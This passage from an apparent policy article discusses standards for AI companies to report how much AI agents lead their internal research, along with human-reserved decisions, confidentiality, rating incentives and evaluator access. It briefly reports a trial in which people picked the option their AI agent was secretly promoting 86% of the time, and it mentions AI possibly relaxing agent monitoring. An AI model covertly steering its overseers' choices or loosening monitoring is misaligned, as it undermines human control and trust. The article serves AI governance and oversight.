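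For research directions, Pistillo and colleagues cite the June list and propose reporting automation levels for each category of task. They also want companies to flag any line of research in which AI leads every task, because a total may not show it. Suppose a company has ten lines of research with ten tasks each. It would report 10% whether AI leads one task in every line or all ten tasks in a single line. In the first case, people still take part closely in every line, but in the second, one line may run with little human direction. The standard would also cover how much computing power agents can use for experiments without asking.

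Companies would list the major decisions they reserve for people and report any that an AI system made anyway. The June list would need new entries for this, because it includes decisions such as what to run next and whether to commit a lot of computing power to a project, but not whether to relax the monitoring of agents.

A person's signature doesn't guarantee that they made the decision. Pistillo and colleagues cite a trial in which people chose the option their AI agent was secretly promoting 86% of the time. How worrying this is depends on how often they would have chosen it anyway. The proposed standard would test for this weakness directly by giving managers deliberately flawed proposals and reporting the share they overrule.

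### Secrets, incentives and upkeep

Companies have good reasons to keep some of this information secret. Chan and colleagues rate the distribution of computing power as highly sensitive because it reveals a company's resources and how productively it uses them. They suggest confidential reports to governments, perhaps with published industry averages. Averages hide little when they cover few companies. If two companies average 30% and one knows its own figure is 26%, it can work out that the other's is 34%. With three companies, it can work out that the other two average 32%.

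Automation levels for broad categories are much less sensitive. Knowing that AI leads 40% of a rival's monitoring work wouldn't tell a company how to build a better monitor. Very detailed categories could reveal more, since a new entry for an unusual training method might alert competitors to the method.

Differences between companies are harder to remove. A company with a few very large training runs organises its work differently from one with thousands of small experiments, and each may interpret "close human direction" in its own way. One solution is for every company to rate the same 50 invented task records along with its own. If one company rated 15 of them AL4 and another rated 20 of them AL4, readers would know that the second was about ten percentage points more generous on identical work.

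Incentives could distort even well-defined ratings. High figures help companies sell AI agents, but Chan and colleagues warn that companies might understate automation for fear of government intervention. The temptation is greatest near a threshold. If a rule required extra inspections once AI led half of a company's research, a company at 52% could avoid them by rating about one in 25 of its AI-led tasks AL3 instead of AL4. Anthropic faced a similar choice when it described a speed-up close to the factor of two in its safety policy. Brinsa reports that METR thought "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

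Outside evaluators can catch such choices only if they see the evidence. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* notes that Anthropic's February 2026 report relied substantially on non-public tests, monitoring and a staff survey. METR had seen some of this evidence through other work with Anthropic.

For its October assessment, METR negotiated terms that other evaluators could copy. Anthropic could remove any non-public information, but METR could disclose that Anthropic had removed material and whether important findings depended on it. METR also published a table of the evidence it could and could not discuss, so readers can see which conclusions they have to take on trust.

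Somebody also has to maintain the list. If each company added tasks whenever its work changed, the lists would soon diverge. If a law fixed the June 2026 version, companies would end up reporting on tasks that no longer existed. A publicly funded centre could issue numbered releases, as one does for O*NET, though AI research would need them far more often than every few years. Pistillo and colleagues expect CAISSI to update its standard over time.

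### Voluntary or required reporting?

Voluntary reporting has produced results quickly. By November 2026, OpenAI had reported results using the June proposal's task categories, and Anthropic had rated its own research on the proposal's levels. Nobody yet knows which measures work best. If a law had passed in July, it might have required every company to report an average rating, which has no clear meaning. Companies may also be more candid when a high number doesn't trigger a penalty. Anthropic argues that public benchmarks can't show how much AI speeds up AI development, and that the evidence has to come from inside companies.

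But a company that volunteers information can choose to publish only what makes it look good, and companies with the most to hide are the least likely to volunteer. A requirement that covered every frontier company would make openness less of a competitive disadvantage, since no company would have to disclose more than its rivals. Pistillo and colleagues doubt that voluntary arrangements will be enough in the long run.

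California has the beginnings of a reporting requirement. Large frontier developers must already publish, and comply with, a framework for handling specified high-risk situations, according to a California State Assembly analysis. Chan and colleagues note that the law also covers how developers manage catastrophic risks from internal use of their own models. The law calls for descriptions, so two companies could comply without publishing any comparable numbers. In November 2026, the state's Government Operations Agency recommended requiring reports similar to Anthropic's automation levels.

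There is a stronger case for requiring a few basic figures than for requiring all of GovAI's or Apollo Research's measures. For each of the June list's six categories, a company could report the share of work at or above each level from 1 to 5, which makes thirty percentages in total. It could also state which version of the list it used and who or what did the rating. Companies could report planted-flaw test results and defect rates voluntarily at first, while evaluators worked out how to make them comparable.
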